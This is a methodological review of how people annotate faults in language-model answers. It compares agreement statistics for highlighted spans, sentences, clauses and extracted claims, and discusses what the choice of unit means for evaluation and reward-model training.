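An exact match is a very strict test for data like these. The finished dataset has 1,448 highlights covering about 115,000 words, or nearly 80 words per highlight. Two people who dislike the same paragraph can easily start or end their highlights a few words apart. The reasons are just as hard to match, because annotators ticked an average of 3.8 per highlight and there are 3,876 ways to tick four of the 19 boxes for dislikes. Calling the agreement "negligible" therefore probably exaggerates how differently people read the answers. A measure that gives credit for overlap, such as gamma, would have shown by how much, but CH-Wang and colleagues don't report one.

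Highlighting added only 36 seconds per pair of answers. After the researchers removed outliers, the full task took 455 seconds, compared with 419 seconds for just choosing the better answer. The researchers suggest that people who compare two long answers already have to read carefully and think of reasons. This seems right, because a pair received about ten highlights, and the extra time allows only 3.5 seconds to select each passage and tick nearly four boxes. Highlighting must have saved time elsewhere, perhaps by making the final choice easier.

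Highlighting faults adds little time to a careful comparison, but it can take longer per answer when it replaces one. In the study by Wu and colleagues, marking faults and comparing answers both took about six minutes per question, but annotators who marked faults covered and corrected only one answer in that time, while those who compared answers covered four.

### Omission or disagreement?

CH-Wang and colleagues argue that low agreement on highlights doesn't mean their annotators disagreed. Nobody had asked them to mark every good and bad point, so an annotator who left a passage unmarked might still find another's mark on it reasonable. The researchers therefore treat the variation as information about the range of people's preferences.

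Two annotators can mark different faults even when they agree completely about what counts as a fault. Suppose an answer has ten faults and each annotator notices a random half of them. On average, they will mark 7.5 faults between them, but only 2.5 of those will have marks from both. The overlap is then a third of the marked faults, and F1 is 0.5.

Some details of the study make it less likely that omission explains all of the disagreement. The instructions asked people to highlight "any sections of text that you liked or disliked", which sounds like a request for all of them, although the guidelines set no number. People also highlighted a lot of text, about 415 words per answer. Everyone had to choose the better answer, so skipped responses can't explain the kappa of 0.47 on that question. An annotator may have overlooked a fault before choosing, but it seems more likely that some of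 the disagreement was real.

*SNAC* (Goyal, Li and Durrett, 2022) offers some direct evidence that annotators miss errors. Three crowdworkers from a pool of eleven marked coherence errors in each of 150 long summaries of books and films, all written by language models. Errors that only one worker marked were usually genuine by the researchers' definition. For example, one summary mentions that a shepherd's reputation makes it difficult for him to find work, without explaining why, and only one of the three annotators marked this. Workers were also more likely to skip a coherence error when the same text contained bad grammar, which suggests fatigue or distraction rather than a difference of opinion.

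Goyal and colleagues also compared one annotator's labels with the combined labels of two others. Recall is the share of the others' errors that this annotator found. Precision is the share of this annotator's errors that at least one of the others found. If every mark is valid, and each annotator independently notices a proportion p of the errors, recall should equal p and precision should equal 1 − (1 − p)². This prediction is very close to the results:

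| Coherence error | Recall | Precision predicted by omission alone | Actual precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| New character without an introduction | 0.71 | 0.92 | 0.88 |
| Abrupt change of scene | 0.36 | 0.59 | 0.58 |
| Reference to something not yet mentioned | 0.17 | 0.31 | 0.31 |

The formula and the predictions would be the same if p were the chance that an annotator minds a given feature of the text, instead of the chance of noticing it. Analysis of the marks alone therefore cannot separate these two explanations or prove that omission explains everything. Goyal and colleagues give both explanations for the low agreement on missing references: individuals overlook some of them, and people have different ideas of what a reader needs to know.

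Someone has to look at the marks and decide whether they are right. Kasner, Zouhar and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs as Span Annotators*, did this for a sample of human annotations. Crowdworkers had highlighted errors in weather forecasts, phone descriptions and football reports that language models had written from structured data. These were fairly skilled workers. Only 50 of the 230 people who took the qualification task passed. Members of the research team then reviewed 108 of the marks:

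| Reviewer's verdict | Marks |
|---|---|
| Correct | 49 |
| Partly correct | 4 |
| Wrong category | 17 |
| Incorrect | 31 |
| Undecidable | 7 |

The reviewers rejected 29% of these marks outright and would have put another 16% in a different category. They should have accepted nearly all of them if omission were the whole explanation, so this is fairly strong evidence that omission isn't the only cause, at least for factual and stylistic errors in this kind of text. The reviewers could be wrong too. When seven members of the team annotated the same 12 texts, their average F1 was only 0.44 and their average gamma 0.40. Reviewers might also be more lenient about likes and dislikes, because it's easier to accept someone else's taste as reasonable than a mistaken fact.

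Even so, people in the same study apparently missed a good deal of faulty text. Kasner and colleagues also had language models highlight errors and reviewed a sample of the models' marks. The marks that reviewers judged correct had a character overlap of only 51% with human marks, even ignoring the error category. Omission and disagreement were both common, and a low agreement score does not distinguish between them.

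A better test would have annotators mark an answer alone, then accept or reject one another's marks without seeing who made them. In the second step, they should also judge some of their own earlier marks and some passages that nobody marked, because people may accept whatever a researcher shows them. If annotators accepted their colleagues' marks almost as often as their own, the original disagreement would come mainly from overlooked faults. If they accepted them only about as often as the unmarked passages, the annotators would actually disagree about what is a fault. The review by Kasner and colleagues comes close to this test, but the reviewers weren't the original annotators and there were no passages for comparison.

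The answer matters for how a team combines annotations. Goyal and colleagues pooled the marks of all three annotators, which is sensible when most marks are valid and each person misses a lot. With marks like the 108 that Kasner and colleagues reviewed, pooling would find more real errors but also include everyone's mistakes. Keeping only the marks that two people share would instead lose real errors. In the example with ten faults, it would discard two-thirds of those that somebody found.

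### Whether, what kind and how far

Annotators can disagree about whether there is a fault, what kind of fault it is, and how far it extends. In the Eiffel Tower answer, one person may wrongly object to "1889" while another accepts it. Two people may both object to the sentence about repainting, but one calls it irrelevant and the other calls it unverifiable. Or both may notice the wrong city, but one highlights "Lyon" and the other highlights "stands in Lyon". Any of these disagreements can lower an agreement score on free spans, but converting the spans to sentences mainly helps with disagreements about how far a fault extends.

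Differences in where annotators start and end a highlight explain some of their disagreement, but often less than one might expect. Goyal and colleagues tested this by replacing overlapping highlights with their combined extent, so that slightly different boundaries no longer counted as disagreement. Alpha among crowdworkers rose from 0.10 to 0.22 for references to things not yet mentioned, and from 0.13 to 0.21 for inconsistencies in the story. These are large relative improvements, but agreement was still poor, so most of the disagreement must have come from something else.

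Abrupt changes of scene show this even more clearly. Annotators had to highlight whole sentences for these errors, so they had little freedom over boundaries. Alpha for crowdworkers was still only 0.30, compared with 0.69 for new characters without an introduction. A new character's name is an obvious place to mark, and it is fairly simple to check whether the summary has already introduced the person. Deciding whether a change of scene is too abrupt takes more judgement. When an annotator reported the same kind of error as the others, the highlights overlapped in 92% of cases for missing references and 98% for new characters.

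Expertise improved agreement but didn't remove the differences between faults. Three researchers who annotated ten of the summaries themselves reached an alpha of 0.91 for new characters, 0.57 for changes of scene, and only 0.25 for missing references, which rose to 0.39 after merging the boundaries.

Disagreement about kind is easiest to see in work on arguments. In *A Corpus for Argumentative Writing Support in German* (Wambsganss, Niklaus and colleagues, 2020), three annotators marked standpoints and the premises behind them in 50 student reviews of business plans. This requires choosing boundaries and labels, as marking faults does. When one annotator marked a standpoint, another marked the same text as a standpoint 55% of the time, marked it as a premise 33% of the time and left it unmarked 12% of the time, so nearly three-quarters of the disagreements about standpoints were about kind.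 This is understandable, because a statement can support one point while needing support itself.

The boundary differences in the same study were mostly trivial. Some annotators included "because" or "I think that" in their highlights and others didn't. Some included the full stop, and some accidentally cut off the first or last letter of a word. Individual annotators were often inconsistent from one highlight to the next, despite three workshops and 15 pages of guidelines.

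Wambsganss and colleagues compared agreement on the free spans with agreement on sentences:

| Label | Unitized alpha, free spans | Alpha, sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Standpoint | 0.44 | 0.55 |
| Premise | 0.48 | 0.51 |
| Unmarked | 0.36 | 0.64 |

Agreement changes most for the unmarked text, which made up only 11% of the tokens. Much of that text was probably in short gaps between highlights, where including or excluding a word like "however" makes a large difference. Agreement on premises improves very little, evidently because most of the disagreement was about the label, which a change of unit can't fix.

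In *Mining Legal Arguments in U.S. Corporate Case Law*, converting free spans to sentences made almost no difference to agreement. Two law students labelled passages in ten court opinions as background facts, rules, analysis, conclusions or procedural history. Average unitized alpha was 0.65 for both the original spans and the sentences. Scores for individual labels ranged from 0.45 for procedural history to 0.88 for background facts, and none changed by more than about 0.01. The students' passages may already have followed sentence boundaries closely, or have been so long that a few extra words made little difference. Partial-credit F1 did improve for three of the five labels, so the students' boundaries varied somewhat, but this had little effect on alpha.

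The two studies are not perfectly comparable, because the legal researchers used the same coefficient before and after the conversion, while Wambsganss and colleagues changed the coefficient along with the unit, which may explain part of their gap. Sentence labels are also not always more reliable than highlights. They help when annotators habitually end their highlights in different places, but much less when annotators disagree about what they are looking at.

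Language models and people also agree less when the category has to match. In the study by Kasner and colleagues, this requirement cut the overlap between correct model marks and human marks from 51% to 24%. A team can reduce this disagreement by merging categories that people confuse, as Wu and colleagues did when they reduced five labels to two, but the merged labels give less information about what to fix.

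Toxic language is unusual because particular words often reveal it. In *Something Just Like TRuST*, Atil, Sureddy and Passonneau (2025) first had students decide whether online messages were toxic, with an alpha of 0.56. Three of the students then marked the words responsible, and alpha for these spans was 0.55, with partial credit for overlap. The median span was a single word, often a slur or an insult, but in a third of the toxic messages it was the entire sentence. Annotators could mark only individual words or the whole sentence, which left few boundaries to disagree about. They had mostly settled whether the messages were toxic by then, so the 0.55 largely measures agreement on where the toxicity lay, which was only moderate even with short and recognisable targets.

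People can also disagree about whether there is a problem even when its location is obvious. *REDACTIONBENCH*, a benchmark for removing private information from documents, has separate labels for details that anyone should remove, text that is safe to leave, and details whose sensitivity depends on the context. For example, a phone number is harmless in a public directory but sensitive in a medical record. Brynjólfsson, Jayakrishnan and colleagues (2026) asked 85 people to redact documents and compared their choices with these labels. People matched the labels for 89.4% of the details that anyone should remove and 94.1% of the safe text, but only 47.7% of the context-dependent details. These figures measure agreement with the benchmark, not between participants. But it's easy to see where a phone number starts and ends, so the 47.7% figure probably reflects different views about privacy much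 more than disagreement about boundaries.

Missing material is the hardest fault to highlight because it has no boundaries in the text. The annotators in *Mining Legal Arguments in U.S. Corporate Case Law* could insert a step that a court's argument needed but did not state. Among the 64 places where the researchers could compare them, both annotators inserted a step in two, only one did in 21, and neither did in 41. They agreed on 67% of the places, but kappa was slightly below zero. By contrast, Wu and colleagues' annotators reached an estimated kappa of 0.60 on whether an answer was missing any information. The tasks are very different, since Wu and colleagues' annotators could compare the answer with source passages, while the legal annotators had to reconstruct a judge's reasoning. But it seems much easier to agree that something is missing than to agree on where it should go.

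## Does rating smaller pieces make judgements more consistent?

If researchers divide an answer into pieces beforehand, annotators can't disagree about where a fault starts or ends, only about whether there is one. The size of the pieces may affect how often they disagree about that. Several studies have found that annotators agree more about facts when they rate smaller pieces, though some of the improvement comes from arithmetic. They seem to agree more about relevance when they rate whole answers.

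Much of the case for rating small pieces comes from *LONGEVAL* (Krishna, Bransom and colleagues, 2023), a study of whether long summaries are faithful to their sources. Of 44 earlier papers in which people evaluated long summaries, 37 had them judge the whole summary and only six used smaller units. *LONGEVAL* compared both approaches on the same 120 summaries of science-fiction stories and biomedical papers. For the smaller units, the researchers split sentences at conjunctions and punctuation, mostly into clauses. Three annotators judged whether the source supported each clause, and a summary's score was the percentage of clauses they accepted. For the whole-summary approach, three people gave each summary a single rating.

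The spread below is the average standard deviation of the three annotators' scores for a summary, on a 100-point scale:

| Summaries | Whole summary | Clauses, averaged |
|---|---|---|
| Science fiction | 18.5 | 6.8 |
| Biomedical | 11.8 | 7.3 |
| Biomedical, with copying of long phrases blocked | 11.7 | 9.3 |
| Average | 14.0 | 7.8 |

Judging clauses cut the spread almost in half, but the size of the unit wasn't the only difference. The clause annotators had passed a test on spotting planted errors, and different people rated the whole summaries. The scales also differed. Whole biomedical summaries received ratings from 0 to 5, so one step was worth 20 points out of 100. If two people choose 4 and the third chooses 3, the standard deviation is already about 10.

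### What averaging contributes

An average of many ratings varies less than a single rating, even if none of the individual ratings is any better. If an annotator's n clause ratings have independent random errors with variance σ², then

variance of the average = σ² / n.

The standard deviation therefore shrinks by a factor of √n. Suppose a summary has 25 clauses, probably close to the number in these summaries, and every annotator accepts each clause at random with probability 0.8. The standard deviation is 100 × √(0.8 × 0.2) = 40 points for one rating and 40 / √25 = 8 points for the average of all 25. These annotators agree on individual clauses only as often as chance predicts, yet the standard deviation of their averages is almost the same as the 7.8 in the table.

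Krishna and colleagues' annotators agreed much more closely than this. All three gave the same verdict on 82% of the science-fiction clauses and 74% of the biomedical ones. Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two annotators, was 0.74 for science fiction and 0.53 for biomedicine. This is good evidence that people can agree on whether a source supports a clause, but it doesn't show that one clause judgement is more reliable than one judgement of a whole summary, because the study compares the two using only averaged scores.

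The researchers also kept only a random half of each annotator's clause ratings. If the errors are independent, halving n should raise the standard deviation by a factor of √2, or 41%, and slightly more here because each annotator kept a different half. The actual increase was 30–40%, close to what averaging predicts. The shortfall suggests that annotators also had habits that affected all their ratings, such as being strict or lenient. If those habits add variance τ², the total variance becomes τ² + σ²/n, and rating more clauses reduces only the second term.

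Averaging clause labels helps anyone who wants a score for a whole summary. On the biomedical summaries, the researchers could estimate the correlation between human scores and automatic metrics to within about 0.15 using clauses, compared with 0.35 using whole-summary ratings. Squeezing the scores into a narrower range wouldn't have improved the estimate, because correlation doesn't depend on scale. But a reward model that learns from individual clause labels doesn't get this benefit, because it trains on the labels before they are averaged.

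### Physicians rating medical advice

Bologna, Pan and colleagues (2025) make a more direct comparison in *LONGQAEVAL*. They took 100 questions that patients had asked on a health platform and collected an answer to each from a physician, GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 405B. Six physicians with 3 to 15 years of experience rated the 300 answers, with three rating each answer. They judged whether it was medically correct, whether it was relevant to the question, and whether it explained the risks.

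The physicians alternated between rating whole answers and rating single sentences, which the researchers highlighted within the full answer. When rating sentences, they rated up to six randomly chosen ones per answer. The researchers randomised the order of the questions, and each physician later rated the same answers in the other format, so differences between people are much less of a concern than in the study of summaries.

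The physicians used a five-point scale, which the researchers reduced to three labels: agree, neutral and disagree. They also combined the sentence ratings into a yes-or-no verdict on the answer. One incorrect sentence made the answer incorrect, while one relevant sentence was enough to make it relevant, and similarly for risks. Agreement, measured by Randolph's kappa, was as follows:

| Judgement | Whole answer | Single sentences | Sentences combined |
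|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.74 | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| Relevance | 0.71 | 0.32 | 0.29 |
| Explanation of risks | 0.24 | 0.43 | 0.27 |

A statistical effect other than averaging could explain the result for correctness. Averaging can't, because the 0.90 measures agreement on single sentences and the rule behind the 0.88 does not average anything.

### Agreement when faults are rare

Unlike ordinary kappa, Randolph's kappa ignores how often annotators use each label and assumes that chance would spread the ratings evenly over the k available labels:

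κ = (Po − 1/k) / (1 − 1/k),

where Po is again the observed agreement. *Assessing the quality of sources in Wikidata across languages* (2021) uses it to avoid the low scores that ordinary kappa can give when one label is rare. The cost is that annotators can get a high score simply because most of the pieces are fine.

For example, suppose two people each fault one randomly chosen sentence in a ten-sentence answer. They will agree on 82% of the sentences on average. Ordinary kappa is 0, as it should be for guesses, but Randolph's kappa is (0.82 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 0.64. Smaller units inflate Randolph's kappa further, because one local fault affects a smaller share of them.

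The physicians' ratings were very skewed. For the three sources of answers, average correctness was between 0.93 and 0.99 by sentence, out of a maximum of 1, and between 0.78 and 0.93 by whole answer. Treating these averages as the share of ratings that were positive gives a rough estimate of ordinary kappa:

| Judgement | Raw agreement | Randolph's kappa | Ordinary kappa, estimated |
|---|---|---|---|
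| Correctness, sentence | 93% | 0.90 | about 0 |
| Correctness, whole answer | 83% | 0.74 | about 0.2 |
| Relevance, sentence | 55% | 0.32 | about 0 |
| Relevance, whole answer | 81% | 0.71 | about 0.3 |

The estimates for correctness depend heavily on how neutral ratings were scored. If a neutral rating counted as half a point in the averages, both estimates could be as high as about 0.5. Either way, the published figures don't establish that the physicians were better at identifying wrong sentences than wrong answers. There were very few errors, so most of their agreement was about sentences that were correct. The advantage of whole answers for relevance is more secure, because it holds whether or not neutral ratings counted as half a point.

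The summaries of stories and papers are a better test of whether people can agree on small factual units, because they contained many errors. Randolph's kappa for the clauses was 0.76 in science fiction and 0.65 in biomedical papers, while Fleiss' kappa was 0.74 and 0.53. Together, these figures imply that the less common verdict made up over a third of the science-fiction ratings and about a quarter of the biomedical ones. Agreement therefore remained reasonable after a proper correction for chance.

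Large units can be skewed in the opposite direction. In *Document-Level Machine Translation Evaluation Project*, Castilho (2021) had professional translators evaluate machine translations. When they judged entire documents in one set of texts, they agreed 100% of the time on whether there was an error, because every document had at least one. Their answers therefore couldn't be used to distinguish good translations from bad ones.

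Another way to test consistency is to ask the same person twice. Bologna and colleagues had each physician re-rate six answers in both formats at the end of the study. Agreement with their own earlier correctness ratings was 97.2% for whole answers but 86.4% by sentence. Agreement on relevance was also lower by sentence (63.9% versus 86.1%), while agreement on risks was higher (66.7% versus 47.2%). These differences weren't statistically significant and, with only 36 repeated answers, could be due to chance. Still, they don't support the idea that physicians judge correctness more consistently one sentence at a time.

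### Faults that a single sentence can't show

Rating smaller units probably makes judgements of some factual errors more consistent. Suppose an answer gives the Eiffel Tower's height and painting schedule correctly but says the tower "stands in Lyon". An annotator who rates only that phrase needs to know what it refers to and where the tower is. An annotator who rates the whole answer also has to check the other details and decide how much one wrong city should count against them. Two people can agree on every fact and still rate the answer differently because they weight the mistake differently.

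Relevance is different, because it depends on the question and the rest of the answer. Bologna and colleagues' definition requires an answer to address all of the patient's concerns, provide the requested details and context, and leave out unrelated information. A single sentence can rarely address every concern, so the physicians had to decide how to apply the definition to a sentence. Suppose someone asks where the Eiffel Tower is and how tall it is. One annotator might accept the sentence about repainting as context while another calls it irrelevant, even though both agree that the whole answer addresses the question.

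People may still be able to agree about relevance in small pieces. Wu and colleagues' annotators reached an estimated kappa of 0.66 on sub-sentences for a group of faults that combined irrelevance with repetition and incoherence. They had the narrower task of marking material that didn't belong, and a sharper definition might have helped the physicians too.

Sentences that are each correct can also be wrong together. For example, two sentences could each recommend a safe dose of a painkiller, but a patient who followed both would take too much. Bologna and colleagues acknowledge that sentence ratings may miss such errors, including dosage errors.

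Missing risk warnings are even harder to judge, because no sentence contains the error and the physicians had to work out what the answer should have said. Agreement was 0.43 on single sentences, but it fell to 0.27 when those ratings were combined into a verdict on the whole answer, barely above the 0.24 for rating whole answers directly. The combining rule is also lenient, because an answer passes if one sentence mentions one risk, even if the answer leaves out a more serious one.

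One solution is to divide up the source instead of the answer. *UniSumEval* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2024) used language models to draft a short list of key facts from each source text and had people check the lists. Annotators then matched each fact to the summary sentences that conveyed it, and a fact with no match counted as an omission. Average alpha was 0.58 for the matching and 0.60 for checking whether sentences contained factual errors. The two tasks aren't perfectly comparable, because annotators had more help with the factual errors, including an automatic verdict and the reasoning behind it. But the result suggests that people can agree on omissions about as well as on errors once they have a list of what should be there.

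Agreement depended more on the kind of text than on the task. Alpha for factual errors ranged from 0.42 for medical literature to 0.78 for everyday topics, and it had a correlation of 0.89 with alpha for matching facts across nine kinds of text. Agreement was generally lower for long and specialised texts, even though the annotators judged small units in all of them.

### When agreement stays high but the ratings change

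Changing the unit can change people's ratings without changing how well they agree. In *How unitizing affects annotation of cohesion*, Ceccaldi, Lehmann-Willenbrock and colleagues (2019) had 99 volunteers rate how well small groups worked together and got along. The researchers split 12 recordings of a bargaining game, each just under a minute long, into clips using five methods. Three used fixed windows of 8, 15 or 21 seconds, one started a new clip when the speaker or thought changed, and one split the recordings at natural breaks in the action.

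Agreement was between 0.94 and 0.98 for every method. The measure was an intraclass correlation, roughly the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between clips. However, the researchers used the version for the average of all the raters, which again benefits from averaging. If R is the reliability of an average over k raters, the reliability of one rater is

R / (k − (k − 1)R).

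Each clip had about seven ratings, so an R of 0.96 for their average corresponds to 0.77 for a single rater. The full range of 0.94 to 0.98 becomes roughly 0.69 to 0.88. Individual raters still agreed well, but averaging made the differences between the methods look smaller.

The scores themselves changed considerably with the way recordings were cut. For how well groups worked on the task, the standard deviation was 2.49 with 21-second windows and 1.28 with clips based on speakers and thoughts. Ceccaldi and colleagues compared the scores with those of an expert who had watched the whole recordings. For how well people got along, the mean squared difference from the expert was 25.4 for the clips based on speakers and thoughts and 6.9 for 21-second windows, although agreement among raters was nearly identical (0.97 and 0.96). Some of this may reflect real changes during a recording, and the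 expert could be mistaken. But cutting a recording can also remove evidence. If a cut separates a harsh remark from the smile that follows it, raters who see only the remark may all agree that it was hostile.

Something similar may have happened with the medical answers. Physician-written answers averaged 0.78 for correctness when rated whole, well below both language models, but 0.99 when rated by sentence, slightly above both. Bologna and colleagues suspect that raters mistook the models' longer answers for more correct ones, and that judging one sentence at a time reduced this bias. This is plausible because the physicians' answers averaged 106 tokens, compared with 124 for GPT-4 and 170 for Llama. Raters may also have marked short answers down for leaving out something important, which sentence ratings would miss. Agreement figures can't show which explanation is right.

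Castilho tested the effect of context with the unit held constant. Eight translators scored sentences in random order, without the surrounding text, and other sentences with the full document available. Context didn't consistently improve agreement:

| Kappa | Isolated sentences | Sentences with the full text |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of meaning, first set | 0.32 | 0.29 |
| Accuracy of meaning, second set | 0.24 | 0.22 |
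| Fluency, first set | 0.29 | 0.16 |
| Fluency, second set | 0.16 | 0.20 |

The translators nevertheless found problems easier to recognise with the full text, and they were more confident in those ratings. If a pronoun refers to something in an earlier sentence, translators who see only the current sentence may all accept a wrong translation, and their agreement would then come partly from lacking the same information. It seems safer to show annotators the whole answer while they judge one sentence, as Bologna and colleagues did, even if measured agreement doesn't improve. *On User Interfaces for Large-Scale Document-Level* (2021) found that translation raters who saw the entire document agreed more on document scores but took considerably longer.

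### Rating only some of the pieces

Rating smaller pieces also takes longer. In a study by Bologna and colleagues, physicians spent an average of 459.8 seconds per answer when rating sentences and 239.3 seconds when rating whole answers. They found rating sentences harder but were equally confident in both kinds of rating. To save time, the researchers suggest having physicians rate only three sentences per answer. In their data, scores based on three sentences correlated above 0.8 with scores based on all six.

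The correlation between the average of three sentence ratings and the average of all six is inflated because the three are part of the six. Even if all six ratings were unrelated random numbers, the correlation would be √(3/6) = 0.71. Krishna and colleagues' results are more convincing. When they kept half of the clause ratings, the ranking of summaries had a Kendall's tau (a stricter measure of correlation between rankings) of 0.78 to 0.89 with the full ranking, while random ratings would give roughly 0.5 to 0.7.

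Halving the number of sentences may also save less than half the time, because annotators still have to read the question and answer first. In a separate test by Krishna and colleagues, people took a median of 116 seconds per clause for the first five clauses of a summary, compared with 41 seconds across all clauses, because they were still getting to know the source. The difference is probably smaller for medical answers, which are much shorter than those sources.

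Sampling works best when faults are common or when the aim is to compare models over many answers. Krishna and colleagues warn that it may miss problems in summaries with very few errors, and the medical answers also had very few. If one sentence out of six is wrong, a random sample of three includes it only half the time. Over hundreds of answers, these misses needn't bias a model's average score. But in training, an answer would get no penalty for its only faulty sentence if the sample missed it.

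## What changes when the unit is a claim?

Unlike its sentences, an answer's claims have to be written out separately, usually by a language model. A second model then checks them. Labeling claims can locate a factual error more precisely than labeling sentences, but people and models disagree about how many claims a text contains. In training, a system also has to trace each verdict back to words in the answer, which may not match the wording of the claim.

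### Writing and checking claims

*Decomposition Dilemmas* (2024) describes the usual procedure. A model breaks the text into claims, the system looks up evidence for each one, a verifier checks whether the evidence supports it, and a rule combines the verdicts.

For *A Claim Decomposition Benchmark for Long-form Answer Verification*, Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2024) had annotators split 500 long Chinese answers into claims by hand. The annotators first set aside opinions, instructions and other sentences with nothing to check, which left 2,484 of 2,907 sentences. They divided these into 4,956 claims, about two per sentence. Each claim had to be indivisible, keep the meaning of the original, be worth checking, and make sense on its own.

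The last requirement is why claims need rewording, a step called decontextualization. The Eiffel Tower answer gives:

| Words in the answer | Claim |
|---|---|
| "completed in 1889" | The Eiffel Tower was completed in 1889. |
| "by Gustave Eiffel's company" | Gustave Eiffel's company completed the Eiffel Tower. |
| "stands in Lyon" | The Eiffel Tower stands in Lyon. |
| "is 330 metres tall" | The Eiffel Tower is 330 metres tall. |
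| "It is repainted about every seven years" | The Eiffel Tower is repainted about every seven years. |

"Lyon" is neither true nor false on its own. To be checkable, the third claim also needs the verb from the words just before "Lyon" and the subject from the start of the sentence, seven words before the verb.

Language models seem to do this rewording fairly well. For *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two researchers checked 410 claims that a model had extracted from 15 answers. Only one claim misstated the answer, and another 13 (3.2%) still needed surrounding text to make sense. But even a rare misstatement can hide an error. Huang (2025) warns in *DecMetrics* that a model may correct a mistake while rewording it. If it writes "The Eiffel Tower stands in Paris", the verifier will approve a claim that the answer never made and miss the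 answer's only error.

### How many claims does a text contain?

The number of claims found in a text depends on the extraction method, although researchers often call these claims "atomic", as if they had a natural smallest size. In *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition*, Wanner, Ebner and colleagues (2024) ran several methods on the same biographies, which 12 language models had written about 500 people. Gunjal and Durrett (2024), in *Molecular Facts*, cite averages from that comparison of between 20.2 and 32.9 claims per biography. Wanner and colleagues' own method extracted 43.5 on average, and about 42 of these followed from the original sentence, so most of the additional claims were legitimate.

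Their method follows the philosopher Bertrand Russell, who described an atomic fact as one thing having a property or being related to another. In a sentence about Alfred Hitchcock's "suspenseful and thrilling films", only this method separated the two adjectives. No method split the date of Hitchcock's death into day, month and year, though it can be split that way. The worked examples in a prompt seemed to matter more than its instructions, since two prompts with different instructions but the same examples gave almost the same number of valid claims.

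The gap between methods' claim counts also depends on the text. In *TriQua*, Liu, Thoma and Rettinger (2026) ran two older extraction methods, RefChecker and VeriScore, with the same language model. On short biographies, RefChecker extracted 3,253 claims and VeriScore extracted 3,567. On 200 longer answers about subjects such as business and virology, RefChecker extracted 5,198 and VeriScore extracted 10,686.

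People also disagree about what counts as one claim. Moramarco, Savkov and colleagues (2021), in *Towards objectively evaluating the quality of generated medical summaries*, asked three physicians to count the "medical facts" in 40 short machine-written summaries of clinical reports. The instructions described the term as vague and left its interpretation to the physicians. In a sentence about an 83-year-old diabetic woman who wanted foot care, one physician counted two facts, another counted three and the third counted five.

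The physicians also counted how many facts were correct and how many appeared in a reference summary. Their agreement was low for the counts but high for ratios of the counts:

| Measure | Krippendorff's alpha |
|---|---|
| Facts in the generated summary | 0.33 |
| Facts shared with the reference | 0.55 |
| Correct facts | 0.34 |
| Share of the summary's facts that are in the reference | 0.87 |
| Share of the reference's facts that are in the summary | 0.90 |
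| Share of the summary's facts that are correct | 0.87 |

Moramarco and colleagues conclude that the ratios are robust to differences in how finely people split facts. That holds under a particular condition. Suppose a text contains T pieces of true information and F pieces of false information, and an evaluator writes a claims for each true piece and b for each false one. The share of claims that are true is then

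aT / (aT + bF).

If a = b, they cancel and the evaluator's habits don't matter. Otherwise the ratio changes, as it does for the Eiffel Tower answer:

| How the answer is split | Claims | False | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The five claims above | 5 | 1 | 20% |
| Every claim divided in two | 10 | 1 | 10% |
| "Lyon" repeated in the claim about height | 5 | 2 | 40% |

Splitting every claim in two changes the ratio in the second row because a false claim rarely splits into two false ones. For example, "The Eiffel Tower stands in Lyon" becomes "The Eiffel Tower stands in a city", which is true, and "That city is Lyon", which is false. The third row is also realistic. Wanner and colleagues found that two popular prompts often produce claims that repeat earlier ones and add a detail, so a single mistake can make several claims false.

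A ratio therefore doesn't show disagreement about units when all the parts of a passage get the same verdict. This was probably the case for the medical summaries, which mostly copied phrases or whole sentences from the reports, so the parts of a sentence would tend to be in the reference together or missing from it together. Nearly all the facts were also correct (at least 97% for every summarising system), and a sentence with no errors has an error rate of zero whether it is split into two facts or five. The physicians found only one hallucination in the 40 summaries, so we can infer little from the 0.87 for correctness about texts that mix true and false statements.

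The biographies did contain such mixtures, and their factual scores changed with the extraction method. The finest method gave a lower score than most of the others, although the arithmetic above suggests it should give the highest, since small mistakes get diluted. Repeated claims in the other methods may partly explain this, but verifiers may also judge very small claims differently. One method turned a mention of civil rights into the claim "Rights are civil", which a verifier is unlikely to find support for in an encyclopedia.

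These differences matter less when researchers average over many texts. In *On the Role of Summary Content Units in Text Summarization Evaluation*, Nawrath, Nowak and colleagues (2024) scored summaries by how much of a reference summary they covered. The units were either facts that people had written out or plain sentences. On a dataset of very short summaries, scores for whole summarising systems correlated with human scores at 0.98 using facts and 0.97 using sentences. For individual summaries, the correlations were 0.70 and 0.37. Crude units can therefore be good enough for ranking systems on a leaderboard but still give poor feedback on single answers, which training depends on.

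### Claim size and the verifier

The claim size that a verifier judges most confidently depends on the verifier, even though smaller claims contain less to get wrong. In *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification*, Lu, Ziems and colleagues (2025) merged single facts into claims that contained two, four, eight or sixteen of them. They measured confidence as the gap between the probabilities a verifier gave to "true" and "false". Among verifiers with retrieved evidence, Llama 3 8B was most confident about single facts, while a smaller model trained for fact-checking was most confident about claims with four.

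Lu and colleagues then trained a small network to decide whether to split each claim further, rewarding splits that raised the verifier's confidence. For claims with two or four facts, confidence was on average 0.07 higher than with four existing methods. On claims from Perplexity AI's search assistant, accuracy was also higher, by 0.12. On claims from ChatGPT, they report higher confidence but negligible gains in accuracy. However, in their results for ChatGPT claims with four facts, accuracy averaged about 0.83 with the existing methods and 0.64 with the new one.

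The older methods' score of 0.83 may not show much ability to tell true claims from false ones. Several of them scored exactly 0.835 on the ChatGPT claims and exactly 0.392 on the equivalent Perplexity claims, as would be expected if they rejected every claim and those were the shares that were false. A method that accepted more claims would then do worse on ChatGPT and better on Perplexity, even if it were no better at telling true claims from false ones, so the 0.12 gain is hard to interpret.

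Splitting a claim can lead to too many rejections because of how the verdicts are combined. Lu and colleagues count the original claim as true only if the verifier accepts every part. If a verifier wrongly rejects 10% of true parts, and its errors are independent, it will accept a true claim with four parts 66% of the time (0.9⁴) and one with eight parts only 43% of the time.

Splitting too little causes the opposite error. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026), which also trains the extraction model to suit the verifier, reports in its error analysis that verifiers tended to accept multi-part claims after finding evidence for only some parts. For example, "The Eiffel Tower stands in Lyon and is 330 metres tall" might pass because the height is right. According to *CREDENCE* (2026), training the extraction model this way improved fact-checking by up to 6.24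 points of macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for each verdict.

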